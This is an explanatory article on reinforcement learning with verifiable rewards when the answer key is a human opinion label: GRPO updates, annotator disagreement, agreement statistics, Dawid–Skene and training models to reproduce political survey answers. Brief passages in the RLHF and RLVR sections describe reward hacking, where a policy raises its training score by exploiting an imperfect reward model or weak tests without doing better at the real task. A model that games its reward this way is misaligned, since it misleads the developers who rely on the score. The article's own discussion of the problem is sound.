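# Human Opinion Labels as Verifiable Rewards in Reinforcement Learning

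## What is a verifiable reward, and how did human opinions come to serve as one?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model answers a question, a program compares the answer with a stored key or runs a test on it, and training makes answers that pass more likely. The method suits mathematics and computer code because a sum has one correct result and software either passes its tests or fails. Since 2025, developers have also used it on tasks where the stored answer is a person's judgement, such as which emotion an actor's face shows or whether a captioned picture is hateful. A recorded judgement used this way is an opinion label. A program can easily check an answer against an opinion label, but it is much less clear what a match establishes.

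### Training by reward

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of writing to give a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The model produces an answer by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Developers then usually train it to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own answers rather than from examples to imitate. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a service that the company is winding down, describes a cycle in which the system samples several answers to the same prompt, a grader gives each one a numerical score, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score is the reward. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a set of probabilities over possible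 answers. Because the algorithm can only strengthen answers that the policy already produces occasionally, a model that never succeeds at a task learns nothing from this procedure.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model, which developers train to predict human preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers do this because people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Their running example comes from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on chatbot answers. When asked who the president of South Africa is, one model named Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and noted that political positions change. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

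From many such choices, developers fit a reward model r that gives every answer a score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, ties the scores to the choices as follows:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores imply that people are equally likely to prefer either answer. A lead of one point implies that they prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73 per cent of the time, and a lead of two points about 88 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The fitted model can then score answers that no human has compared, and the policy trains with those scores as rewards.

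Because r is an estimate, a policy trained hard to raise it may find answers that the reward model overrates. This is a case of reward hacking, which means raising the training score without doing better at what the score was meant to measure. To limit this, developers usually subtract a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model.

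### Replacing the preference model with a check

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented family of language models. Its method keeps the RLHF objective, including the penalty, but replaces the reward model with a checking function. The function returns a fixed reward if the answer is correct (10 in *Tulu 3*, 1 in most later work) and 0 otherwise. The simplest version is a match reward, which is 1 if the model's final answer equals the label and 0 otherwise.

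The Tulu training set contained 29,946 prompts. About half were mathematics problems with a stored answer, and the rest were instructions with constraints that a program could check. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 84.3 to 87.6 per cent. The 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed at 93.5 per cent, close to the maximum. When the team added the old reward model's scores to the check, results became noisier.

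Practitioners have several reasons to prefer a check to a learned reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on this kind of training, points out that a program returns the same score every time with very little compute, whereas a learned reward model has flaws the policy can exploit. *VERIFY-RL* (2026) follows the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in using rule-based rewards, citing reward hacking and the extra work of training another model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) goes furthest and lists the "absence of reward model error" as the key advantage of RLVR. The only failure it allows for is an incorrect answer that passes the check, such as code that exploits weak tests. It assumes that the answer key is correct. That is reasonable for a sum, and the domains the guide lists are all similar: mathematics, code, formal logic, factual look-up and games.

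### One update in numbers

Many of these systems turn rewards into updates with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a separate value model, often as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO does without it. For each prompt it samples a group of answers and uses their average reward as the expectation. The advantage of answer i, which sets the direction and strength of the update, is

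Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy gives eight answers and three of them match the key. The rewards are three 1s and five 0s.

- The mean is 3/8 = 0.375.
- The standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484.
- Each matching answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29.
- Each of the others has an advantage of (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77.

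The algorithm raises the probability of every token in the three matching answers, including the reasoning before the final word, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other five. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change these probabilities.

A match gets a larger advantage when fewer answers in the group match. If only one answer in eight had matched, its advantage would have been about +2.65. If all eight had matched, or none, every reward would equal the mean and the policy would learn nothing from the group. Some versions, such as the one in *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025), don't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, which here is +0.625 for a match and −0.375 for a non-match.

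The formula takes only rewards as input. *DeepSeekMath* got its rewards from a learned model, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) uses the same formula with rewards from a rule-based check. The formula would work equally well with rewards from an answer key of human opinions.

### Beyond mathematics and code

*What Broke & Why* advises developers to make a task verifiable if they can, but simple rules can check only some answers. In the preprint of *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3 per cent of the mathematics problems they took from real examinations had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. The share was 45.4 per cent across a wider range of subjects. A medical student's answer, for example, may be correct but share few words with the reference answer.

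In the version of the paper published in 2026, Su and colleagues replaced the rule with a language model acting as verifier. They took college-level questions in 48 subjects, removed the multiple-choice options, and kept the correct option as a reference answer. The verifier reads the question, the last line of the policy's answer and the reference, and judges whether the two match. The reward is soft, meaning that it can take any value from 0 to 1:

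reward = P(match) / (P(match) + P(no match))

If the verifier gives "match" a probability of 0.6 and "no match" 0.2, the reward is 0.75.

With the same base model and training algorithm, soft rewards brought accuracy to 31.2 per cent, against 24.2 per cent for exact matching. In the humanities the figures were 35.6 and 27.7 per cent. The gap widened as the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, with accuracy rising from 30.8 to 35.0 per cent under soft rewards and falling from 26.2 to 16.9 per cent under exact matching. This is strong evidence that rigid matching was an obstacle to using RLVR in fields such as law or medicine.

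Su and colleagues compared their verifiers with human judges on 500 answers and found about 93 per cent agreement. This is not evidence that the reference answers are correct, because both the verifiers and the judges were asked only whether an answer matched the reference. One philosophy item quotes the Chinese sage Laozi on knowing the world without leaving one's door, and the reference answer is that he "denies the decisive role of practice in understanding". That is an interpretation in the vocabulary of Marxist philosophy, and a student of Taoism might well offer another and score close to 0. Rewards can fall between 0 and 1, but a reward of 0.6 reflects the verifier's doubt about whether two phrases mean the same thing, not the share of people who accept the interpretation.

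### Opinions as the key

In other work, the answer key is openly a matter of human perception. Zhao, Wei and Bo (2025), in *R1-Omni*, used RLVR to train a model to recognize emotions in video. They describe RLVR as a method for "tasks where outcomes can be objectively verified", and give a reward of 1 when the predicted emotion matches the "ground truth". But in the prompt, they ask the model which emotion "is the most obvious to you", which is a request for an impression.

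The ground truth came from two collections of labelled clips, MAFW and DFEW (Dynamic Facial Expression in the Wild). To build DFEW, Jiang, Zong and colleagues (2020) had ten trained annotators watch each film clip and choose one of seven emotions. A clip received a single label only if enough annotators agreed. Pandey, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree with the Majority*, give the threshold as six votes. Of 16,372 clips, 12,059 met it. Jiang and colleagues also released the full vote counts, but a match reward does not use them.

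Zhao and colleagues report that their model, trained with these labels as rewards, reached 65.8 per cent accuracy on DFEW, measured against the human labels. A model that learned the same labels by supervised fine-tuning reached 60.2 per cent. The gap was wider on a separate set of clips with professional actors, 43.0 per cent against 29.3. The comparison does not isolate the effect of RLVR, because they had also trained their model on 580 videos with written-out reasoning before reinforcement learning.

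Researchers have also used human labels as rewards in content moderation. *ExPO-HM* (2025) first trains a model on the annotators' guidelines, presented as a policy manual, then uses GRPO to train it to detect hateful memes. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision* (2026) rewards a model for assigning the correct class to hateful and propagandistic memes. In *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026), part of the reward is 1 when the majority label from several models matches the annotators' majority label.

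Opinion labels come in several kinds, and they record quite different things:

- One respondent's survey answer. A woman tells a pollster that she trusts the courts "a fair amount", and a model asked to predict her answer earns the reward for choosing the same option.
- A majority vote. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a clip that six annotators label "neutral" and four label "sad". The key is "neutral", the majority label, and a model that answers "sad" scores no better than one that answers "angry".
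- An expert's ruling under a written policy. OpenAI's guide imagines a company answering customers' security questions from an internal document. Asked whether it encrypts data in transit, the key reads "needs review", because the document does not explicitly mention it.
- A preference between two texts. In the PRISM pair about South Africa, the key would be "second answer". The same choice that helps to fit a reward model in RLHF can serve directly as something to match.

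### The six-to-four comment

Suppose ten annotators read a comment under a news article and decide whether it is hateful. Six say it is hateful and four say it is not. The developers store the majority label, "hateful", as the answer key.

To score a model's answer they need only a string comparison. The string-check grader in OpenAI's *Graders* returns 1 if the output equals the reference and 0 otherwise, whatever the reference happens to be. Here it is at work on a sum and on the comment, with eight sampled answers each:

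| | A sum | The comment |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | What is 17 + 25? | Is this comment "hateful" or "not hateful"? |
| Origin of the key | Arithmetic | Six votes out of ten |
| Stored key | 42 | hateful |
| Sampled answers | Three say 42, five give other numbers | Three say "hateful", five say "not hateful" |
| Rewards | Three 1s, five 0s | Three 1s, five 0s |
| Advantages | +1.29 and −0.77 | +1.29 and −0.77 |

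Once the key is stored, the two columns show the same computation. The file the program reads doesn't include the four dissenting votes, so they cannot affect the update. Unlike the answer to the sum, though, the "hateful" key depends on the annotators' opinions. If two of the six "hateful" votes had gone the other way, the key would have been "not hateful", and the same eight answers would have produced five matches, with an advantage of +0.77 for each "not hateful" and −1.29 for each "hateful".

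OpenAI's guide recommends reinforcement fine-tuning for unambiguous tasks, and warns that a task may need revision if conscientious experts, working independently from the same instructions, do not converge on the same answers. The guide does not specify how much convergence is enough. Requiring full agreement would exclude 73 per cent of the clips in DFEW's test set, since Pandey and colleagues found that all ten annotators agreed on only 3,114 of the 11,697.

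## When is a label wrong, and when is it only contested?

In the six-to-four example, four of the ten annotators said that the comment was not hateful. If they misread it, their votes are label errors, which are labels that fail to record what a person judged, or would have judged with due care. If they read it carefully and still disagreed with the other six, the label is contested, meaning that careful people give different answers. A developer can correct an error by asking again, but changing a contested label only replaces one person's opinion with another's.

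### Why annotators differ

Aroyo and Welty (2015), whose scheme is the starting point for *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), traced disagreement to the content, the guidelines and the annotators. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, and arrived at five sources. For the comment under the news article, they might look like this:

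- Error. A tired annotator scans for slurs instead of reading, and misses the point of the comment.
- Ambiguity. The instructions don't say whether contempt for a political party counts as hate.
- Impossibility. The comment is a reply, and the annotator can't see what it replies to.
- Subjectivity. Everyone understands the comment and the instructions, but some find the joke cruel and others find it harmless.
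- Identity. The task calls for human opinions, and an annotator pastes in a chatbot's answer.

Only error and identity produce labels that are strictly wrong. Ambiguity and impossibility produce contested labels that clearer instructions or more context might settle, but more information would not settle a difference in values. Harvey and colleagues suggest better instructions for subjectivity too. Such instructions can get annotators to agree, but they do so by telling annotators which standard to apply, so the labels record that standard rather than the annotators' opinions.

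Harvey and colleagues describe annotation managers who treated low agreement as annotator error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. Withholding pay doesn't fix unclear instructions, which can also cause low agreement.

### Asking annotators to review their own labels

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate errors from real variation by having annotators judge their own work. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a second sentence is true, false or neither, given the first. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs and wrote a one-sentence reason for every label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, without names, and said which made sense. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still thought their own reason made sense.

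According to the first sentence in one pair, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and according to the second, they can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered "true", one "false" and two "neither". On review, the annotators who had answered "true" and "false" rejected their own labels, although the other annotators disagreed about the reasoning behind "false".

Of the 500 pairs, 188 (37.6 per cent) contained at least one such error. Removing the errors lowered the average number of different labels per pair only from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the variation remained. The error rate is probably higher than in ordinary data, because the pairs came from a collection in which earlier annotators had disagreed. An annotator who drops a label after reading three colleagues' reasons may also have changed their mind rather than noticed a mistake.

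Other researchers try to rule out unclear guidelines before they collect labels. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 trial items to find gaps in the instructions, then had five annotators label every item. All five chose different labels on only about 1 per cent of items, and the paper concludes that the remaining disagreement does not come from unclear guidelines. This inference is weak because complete divergence can be rare even when the labels mean nothing. Five people choosing at random among five categories would all differ less than 4 per cent of the time.

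### Errors peculiar to surveys

A survey respondent reports an opinion, so it may seem that the answer cannot be wrong. But the answer depends on how the pollster asks. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives several measured cases:

- Wording. In January 2003, 68 per cent of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq. When the question added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties", 43 per cent did.
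- Options. After the 2008 presidential election, 58 per cent chose the economy as the issue that mattered most to their vote when it appeared on a list of five. Only 35 per cent named it when they answered in their own words.
- Order. In December 2008, 88 per cent said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country if they had just answered a question about President Bush. Without that question first, 78 per cent did.

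Each of these answers may accurately record what the respondent thought about that question at that moment. It becomes a label error when a developer stores it as the answer to a different question, such as whether the person supported the war. To avoid this, the developer would need to include in the model's prompt the question's exact wording, the answer options and any earlier questions that affected the answer.

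Respondents also make plain mistakes. In a YouGov experiment with matrix questions, where one instruction covers a list of items, some people apparently answered the question they expected to see rather than the one asked. The answers made ideological sense only after the researchers moved the word "ban" from the shared instruction to each item.

People may also answer differently when asked again. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) measured this in annotators rather than survey respondents. Two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. One annotator's new scores correlated with their earlier ones at only 0.58 and the other's at 0.42, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The two annotators' new scores correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.68.

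*Consistency is Key* (2023) argues for asking annotators the same question again later. If an annotator reverses a label after a month, the first answer was probably a slip or a close call. A real difference of opinion is more likely if the annotator repeats a label that colleagues disagree with. Researchers seldom check for this consistency. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research, reported it.

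### What agreement statistics measure

Most developers have a single round of labels, and judge its quality by how far the annotators agree. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out the common measures. Raw agreement, Pₒ, is the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. Since some matches happen by luck, Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement to expect by chance, Pₑ, given how often each annotator uses each label:

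κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means that the annotators disagree more than chance would predict. Suppose that two annotators label 100 comments from each of two websites:

| | Website A | Website B |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "hateful" | 40 | 5 |
| Both say "not hateful" | 40 | 85 |
| They disagree | 20 | 10 |
| Share each annotator calls "hateful" | 50% | 10% |
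| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The annotators agree more often on website B, but kappa is lower there because it corrects for chance agreement, and two people who rarely label a comment "hateful" would agree on most comments by chance. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox.

Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead. With Dₒ as the observed disagreement and Dₑ as the disagreement to expect by chance,

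α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. It can also weight disagreements on a rating scale by how far apart the ratings are. For the two websites, alpha is 0.60 and 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

None of these formulas accounts for why two labels differ. Kappa would be 0.60 whether the 20 disputed comments on website A all came from slips or all came from considered disagreements over values. High agreement doesn't establish that the labels are right either. Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators can agree because they share a misreading of the concept.

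Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, show how much a low value can hide. Three annotators described what Reddit comments implied, including whether the implication concerned harm, someone's qualities or someone's behaviour. On that choice of category, Fleiss's kappa (a version for three or more annotators) was 0.06 for the English comments, which is close to chance. The annotators then went back over 47 comments to work out why they had differed:

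| Category chosen for the implication | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Same answer from the start | 38% |
| Error by at least one annotator | 11% |
| Different answers, all correct | 23% |
| Different but defensible interpretations | 15% |
| Unresolved disagreement | 9% |
| A mixture that included unresolved disagreement | 4% |

"Different answers, all correct" includes, for example, a comment on the 2023 earthquake in Turkey that both described harm to Muslim Turks and accused President Erdoğan of bad behaviour. One annotator recorded the harm and another recorded the accusation. The annotators were reviewing their own work and may have been generous, and they had already agreed on the basic questions about these 47 comments, such as whether each was toxic. Even so, most of the disagreement that kappa measured here was not a conflict of opinion.

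### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979) devised the best-known method for combining conflicting labels. They had patient records in mind, where several observers may note different answers to a question that has one true answer. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, place it among the classical models that estimate hidden true labels together with each annotator's reliability. Starting from something like a majority vote, it alternates between two steps:

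1. Estimate the true label of each item, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with those estimates, and update the annotator's estimated error rates.

The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. For a simple version of step 1, suppose "hateful" and "not hateful" are equally likely beforehand and annotators err independently. An annotator who is right with probability q then multiplies the odds in favour of their answer by q / (1 − q).

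If the six people who voted "hateful" are right 60 per cent of the time and the four who voted "not hateful" are right 80 per cent of the time, the odds that the comment is hateful are (0.6/0.4)⁶ × (0.2/0.8)⁴ ≈ 0.044, a probability of about 4 per cent. The model therefore labels the comment "not hateful" despite the majority vote, which is useful if the six were careless.

Now suppose that all ten are right 80 per cent of the time. The odds become 4⁶ / 4⁴ = 16, a probability of 94 per cent. With 100 such annotators who split 60 to 40, the odds are 4²⁰, more than a trillion to one. Even if each were right only 60 per cent of the time, the odds would exceed 3,000 to one. The proportions are the same as with ten annotators, but the model now makes the majority label practically certain. That makes sense if there is a fact that 40 people missed. On a contested comment there may be no such fact,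 and then the certainty comes entirely from assuming that one label must be true.

The same assumption distorts the model's estimates of annotator reliability. Annotators who regularly take offence at comments the majority finds harmless will look unreliable, so the model gives their votes less weight throughout the dataset.

### Disagreement as information

Researchers in another tradition, including Aroyo and Welty, treat disagreement as information about the item. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Plank prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right.

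Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, go further and argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their votes is the correct thing to learn. They trained classifiers once on majority labels and once on soft labels, which give the share of annotators who chose each answer. Accuracy rose from 51.8 to 55.3 per cent on sentence pairs, and did not change significantly on politeness ratings or ambiguous photographs. The KL divergence between the predictions and the annotators' votes fell by 13, 16 and 32 per cent respectively. (Singh and colleagues give the average as 32 per cent, but their results work out at about 20.)

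There is also evidence that vote splits reflect something in the text. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked three language models how likely news sentences were to be factual, opinion or mixed. When a model was more confident that a sentence was factual or opinion, a larger share of the five human annotators had usually chosen that label. Annotator mistakes spread randomly across the sentences would not produce this pattern, but mistakes concentrated on difficult sentences might.

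The argument for soft labels depends heavily on the disagreement being legitimate. The annotators in *VariErr NLI* withdrew about 11 per cent of their own explanations, and a soft label would copy such errors into the target. Small samples also make vote shares unreliable. If a population were split exactly in half over a comment, ten randomly chosen people would cast six or more "hateful" votes about 38 per cent of the time. Developers who train on vote shares therefore need to remove errors and ask enough people.

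### The agreement ceiling

Disagreement also limits how often a model can match people. Suppose a model sees only the comment and must give one answer. If 60 per cent of annotators would call the comment hateful, the best it can do is answer "hateful" and match a randomly drawn annotator 60 per cent of the time. Over a dataset, the limit is the share of annotators who choose the most popular answer to each comment, averaged across comments.

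If annotators are unanimous on half the items in a dataset and split 60 to 40 on the rest, the majority share averages 80 per cent. A model that gives one answer per item can therefore match a randomly drawn annotator at most 80 per cent of the time. Two randomly drawn annotators would agree with each other 76 per cent of the time, because on the split items they agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. So a model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, and James cites a warning against treating agreement between annotators as a hard ceiling on performance.

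The 80 per cent limit doesn't apply when developers score a model against majority labels, because a model that always gave the majority answer would score 100 per cent. It also doesn't apply to a model that is given each respondent's identity, because it can give different answers for different people.

### How collection shapes the key

Vote shares depend on whom the developers ask. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares three collections of preferences between chatbot answers. HH has 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, and PRISM has 27,172 from 1,500. Both have one annotator per prompt, which makes it very hard to tell whether an unusual choice is a slip or a widely shared opinion. The paper's own collection, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India,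 and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The annotators came through a data-labelling platform, and a subset of 2,215 is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education or region.

Labels also depend on which replies people can choose from. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, the data can't record the religious preference. In tests with everyday prompts, ordinary sampling produced a reply reflecting traditional values in only 15 per cent of sets of four. When the researchers asked a model to write four replies with diverse values, the figure rose to 60 per cent. They used this method for Community Alignment.

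Annotators may also see a machine's suggestion before they answer. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026), 18 volunteers marked events in surveillance-style videos and labelled them, for instance as normal or abnormal. Each labelled five videos from scratch and five with a model's suggestions on screen. The suggestions cut the average time by 23 per cent and raised chance-corrected agreement between annotators from 0.62 to 0.67.

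The volunteers converged mostly on where events began and ended. The variety of event labels, measured as entropy, hardly changed (1.18 without suggestions, 1.17 with them), and the variety of normal/abnormal judgements fell slightly, from 0.64 to 0.60. The volunteers relabelled half of the suggested segments and accepted only 24 per cent unchanged, so they were not simply approving the model's suggestions. But they never deleted a suggestion, and Gutiérrez and colleagues caution that the study is too small to rule out a subtler bias towards the model's suggestions. If there was such a bias, some of the labels record judgements that the volunteers would not have made alone, and the higher agreement score would make those labels look more reliable.

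## Can a model learn to give the answers a person gave in a survey?

A survey answer records what a single person said, so unlike a majority label, it can serve as an answer key without the developer discarding anybody's dissent. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) used such answers as a match reward to train models to answer political questions as particular people and parties had. On questions held back from training, their best models gave the right answer about three times in four for Swiss candidates and German parties, and about three times in five for American voters.

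### One model for each person

Most earlier simulations describe a person in the prompt, for instance as a Democrat of a certain age, and rely on what the model has already learned about such people. Berdoz and colleagues trained a separate version of the model on the answers of each person or party, which made 45 versions for each base model and training method. The prompt gave only a nationality, so a version could learn anything else about its person or party only from those answers.

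The model writes a short piece of reasoning and then a final answer. The reward has three parts:

R = 0.25 × R_format + 0.01 × R_length + 1 × R_correct

- R_format gives one point for each of the four tags that mark off the reasoning and the answer, so its maximum is 4.
- R_length is −|L − L*|, where L is the length of the reasoning in tokens and L* is a target length.
- R_correct is the match reward, with the survey answer as the key.

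A correctly formatted answer that matches the survey and runs 20 tokens over the target earns 1 − 0.2 + 1 = 1.8. With the wrong final answer, it earns 0.8. Formatting is worth as much as correctness at first, but once every answer in a group has all four tags, formatting adds the same amount to each, and GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group average. The reward still depends on the length of the reasoning, but not on its content. A matching answer earns no more than a non-matching one if its reasoning is 100 tokens further from the target.

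In most versions, supervised fine-tuning came before reinforcement learning. The Swiss and US surveys record answers without reasons, so Berdoz and colleagues had a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, write arguments for and against each proposal. The German questionnaires already included the parties' comments.

The three datasets differ a good deal in size:

- Swiss candidates. Eighteen candidates in the 2023 national elections, three from each of six parties, answered 60 policy questions for smartvote, a service that matches voters with candidates. The training set has 48 of the questions and the test set has 12, one per topic. Berdoz and colleagues merged "rather yes" with "yes" and "rather no" with "no".
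- German parties. Six parties stated their positions for Wahl-O-Mat, a similar service, in elections from 2021 to 2025. Each party has between 646 and 760 training questions. The test is a separate questionnaire of 30 questions from 2024, and the possible answers are yes, neutral and no.
- US respondents. The 21 respondents took part in the 2020 American National Election Studies (ANES), a large academic survey. Three come from each point on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. Each has 67 training questions and 12 test questions, again with the answers yes, neutral and no.

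### Results

Berdoz and colleagues report macro-F1, which scores the model on each answer option and averages the scores. Each option's score combines how often the model was right when it chose that option with how often it chose that option when the person did. A rare answer counts as much as a common one, so a model that always answers "yes" scores badly even if most of the true answers are "yes".

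| Macro-F1, per cent | Swiss candidates | German parties | US respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Always the most common training answer | 37.4 | 27.4 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: examples in the prompt | 56.0 | 28.2 | 23.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: supervised only | 63.4 | 49.0 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: GRPO only | 55.1 | 37.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: supervised, then GRPO | 66.9 | 52.5 | 40.7 |
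| Magistral 24B: examples in the prompt | 66.2 | 26.2 | 19.2 |
| Magistral 24B: supervised only | 67.6 | 51.9 | 39.2 |
| Magistral 24B: GRPO only | 60.6 | 51.0 | 43.8 |
| Magistral 24B: supervised, then GRPO | 70.7 | 53.2 | 45.4 |

The combination also scored highest on all three datasets with a third model, Qwen3 8B, which makes it the best method in eight of nine comparisons. The exception is Llama on the US data, where supervised training alone scored 42.8 and the combination scored 40.7.

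GRPO without a supervised start usually did worse than supervised training alone, probably because an untrained model rarely gives the person's answer to some questions, which leaves few matches to reinforce. On the German test, Llama reached 60.6 per cent accuracy when trained only with GRPO and 75.1 per cent with supervised training followed by GRPO. Always giving each party's most common training answer would have scored about 61 per cent, based on the answer shares that Berdoz and colleagues list.

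The experiments don't isolate the effect of reasoning, despite the paper's title. The supervised models also learned to write reasoning before answering, and no model was trained with reinforcement learning but without reasoning. The gain therefore shows that extra training on the match reward helps. Evidence on reasoning itself is mixed. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found no significant difference between prompting models to answer directly and prompting them to reason step by step. In *Survey Response Generation* (2025), models predicted individuals best when they had to pick an option directly, and second best when they reasoned before answering.

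*Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) compares training methods on OpinionQA, a collection of Pew survey questions. The models predicted the most common answer in a demographic group, such as liberals. Llama 3 8B scored 67.7 per cent after supervised training on the answers alone and 65.8 per cent after training to imitate another model's reasoning. It scored 72.3 per cent when it wrote its own reasoning and was rewarded for matching the group's most common answer. Reasoning seems to help here only when combined with the reward.

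### Twelve questions and three answers

With 12 test questions, each answer changes the model's accuracy for a respondent by 8.3 percentage points. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time in the long run, its score on 12 questions would typically be about 14 points higher or lower by chance alone. A single respondent's score is therefore a poor measure of the model's accuracy. The average over 21 respondents is steadier, but it still depends on the same 12 questions.

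Berdoz and colleagues' significance tests compare eight rounds of answers sampled from the same trained models, so they account for randomness in the models' output but not for the choice of people or questions. Supervised training's two-point lead on the US data might disappear with another 12 questions. Plain accuracy was almost the same, at 58.8 per cent for supervised training and 59.2 per cent for the combination.

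The US labels also depend on how the researchers recoded them. ANES questions come in many formats, and Berdoz and colleagues turned each into a statement or a yes-no question. One original item asks how often women who demand equality are "actually seeking special favors". The rewritten version states that they are, and the researchers tried two ways of converting the answers:

| Original answer | Conservative scheme | Aggressive scheme |
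|---|---|---|
| Always | Yes | Yes |
| Most of the time | Yes | Yes |
| About half the time | Neutral | Yes |
| Some of the time | No | Yes |
| Never | No | No |

A respondent who chose "some of the time" counts as rejecting the statement under one scheme and accepting it under the other. The main results use the conservative scheme. Llama's score after both stages of training was 40.7 under that scheme and 45.3 under the aggressive one, although the respondents' opinions were the same. This gap is more than twice the difference between the two training methods. If a respondent would have answered the rewritten question differently, the recoded answer is a label error, and the match reward trains the model to reproduce it.

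Much of the improvement came from having fewer "neutral" labels. Under the conservative scheme, "neutral" can stand for "about half the time", "neither agree nor disagree" or "makes no difference", which are different opinions. The models were worst at predicting "neutral" answers, and their accuracy was lower for respondents who gave them more often (a correlation of −0.68).

When Berdoz and colleagues left neutral answers out of the scoring, Llama's US accuracy rose to 71.4 per cent with both supervised training and reinforcement learning, but only to 62.5 per cent with supervised training alone. So reinforcement learning helped on questions where respondents took a side. Since the two models were almost equally accurate when neutral answers were included, the supervised model was evidently better on those answers.

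Even with perfect coding, respondents' inconsistency would limit how accurately a model could predict their answers. Berdoz and colleagues acknowledge this, but they couldn't estimate the limit because they had no repeated answers from the same respondents.

### Left, right and centre

Models of left-wing Swiss candidates scored higher than models of centrist or right-wing ones. The same pattern was weaker in the US data. Right-wing respondents there gave neutral answers most often, and the difference between centre and right almost disappeared under the aggressive scheme, so some of the pattern may come from the recoding.

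Many researchers have found that language models lean left, which could make left-wing views easier for them to learn. To test this explanation, Berdoz and colleagues reversed every Swiss answer and trained Llama again. If the base model's politics were the whole cause, right-wing candidates with reversed answers should have become nearly as easy to predict as left-wing candidates with their real answers. They did become easier to predict, but they still scored below those left-wing candidates. Left-wing candidates with reversed answers became about as hard to predict as right-wing candidates had originally been.

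Berdoz and colleagues suggest that left-wing profiles may be intrinsically easier to model. This is tentative because each group had six candidates and each candidate had 12 test questions. Reversing a right-wing candidate's answers is also an imperfect way to create a left-wing candidate, because on questions where both sides agree, it produces an answer that neither side gives.

The researchers also placed the candidates on a political map, then recalculated each position with the model's predictions in place of the candidate's 12 test answers. Overall, the positions shifted towards the centre-right. Left-wing and centrist candidates moved to the right and became more conservative, while right-wing candidates moved to the left. Prediction errors would produce some movement towards the middle anyway, since a wrong prediction for someone at the far left of the map can hardly move them further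 left. These errors don't explain the shift towards conservative positions as easily.

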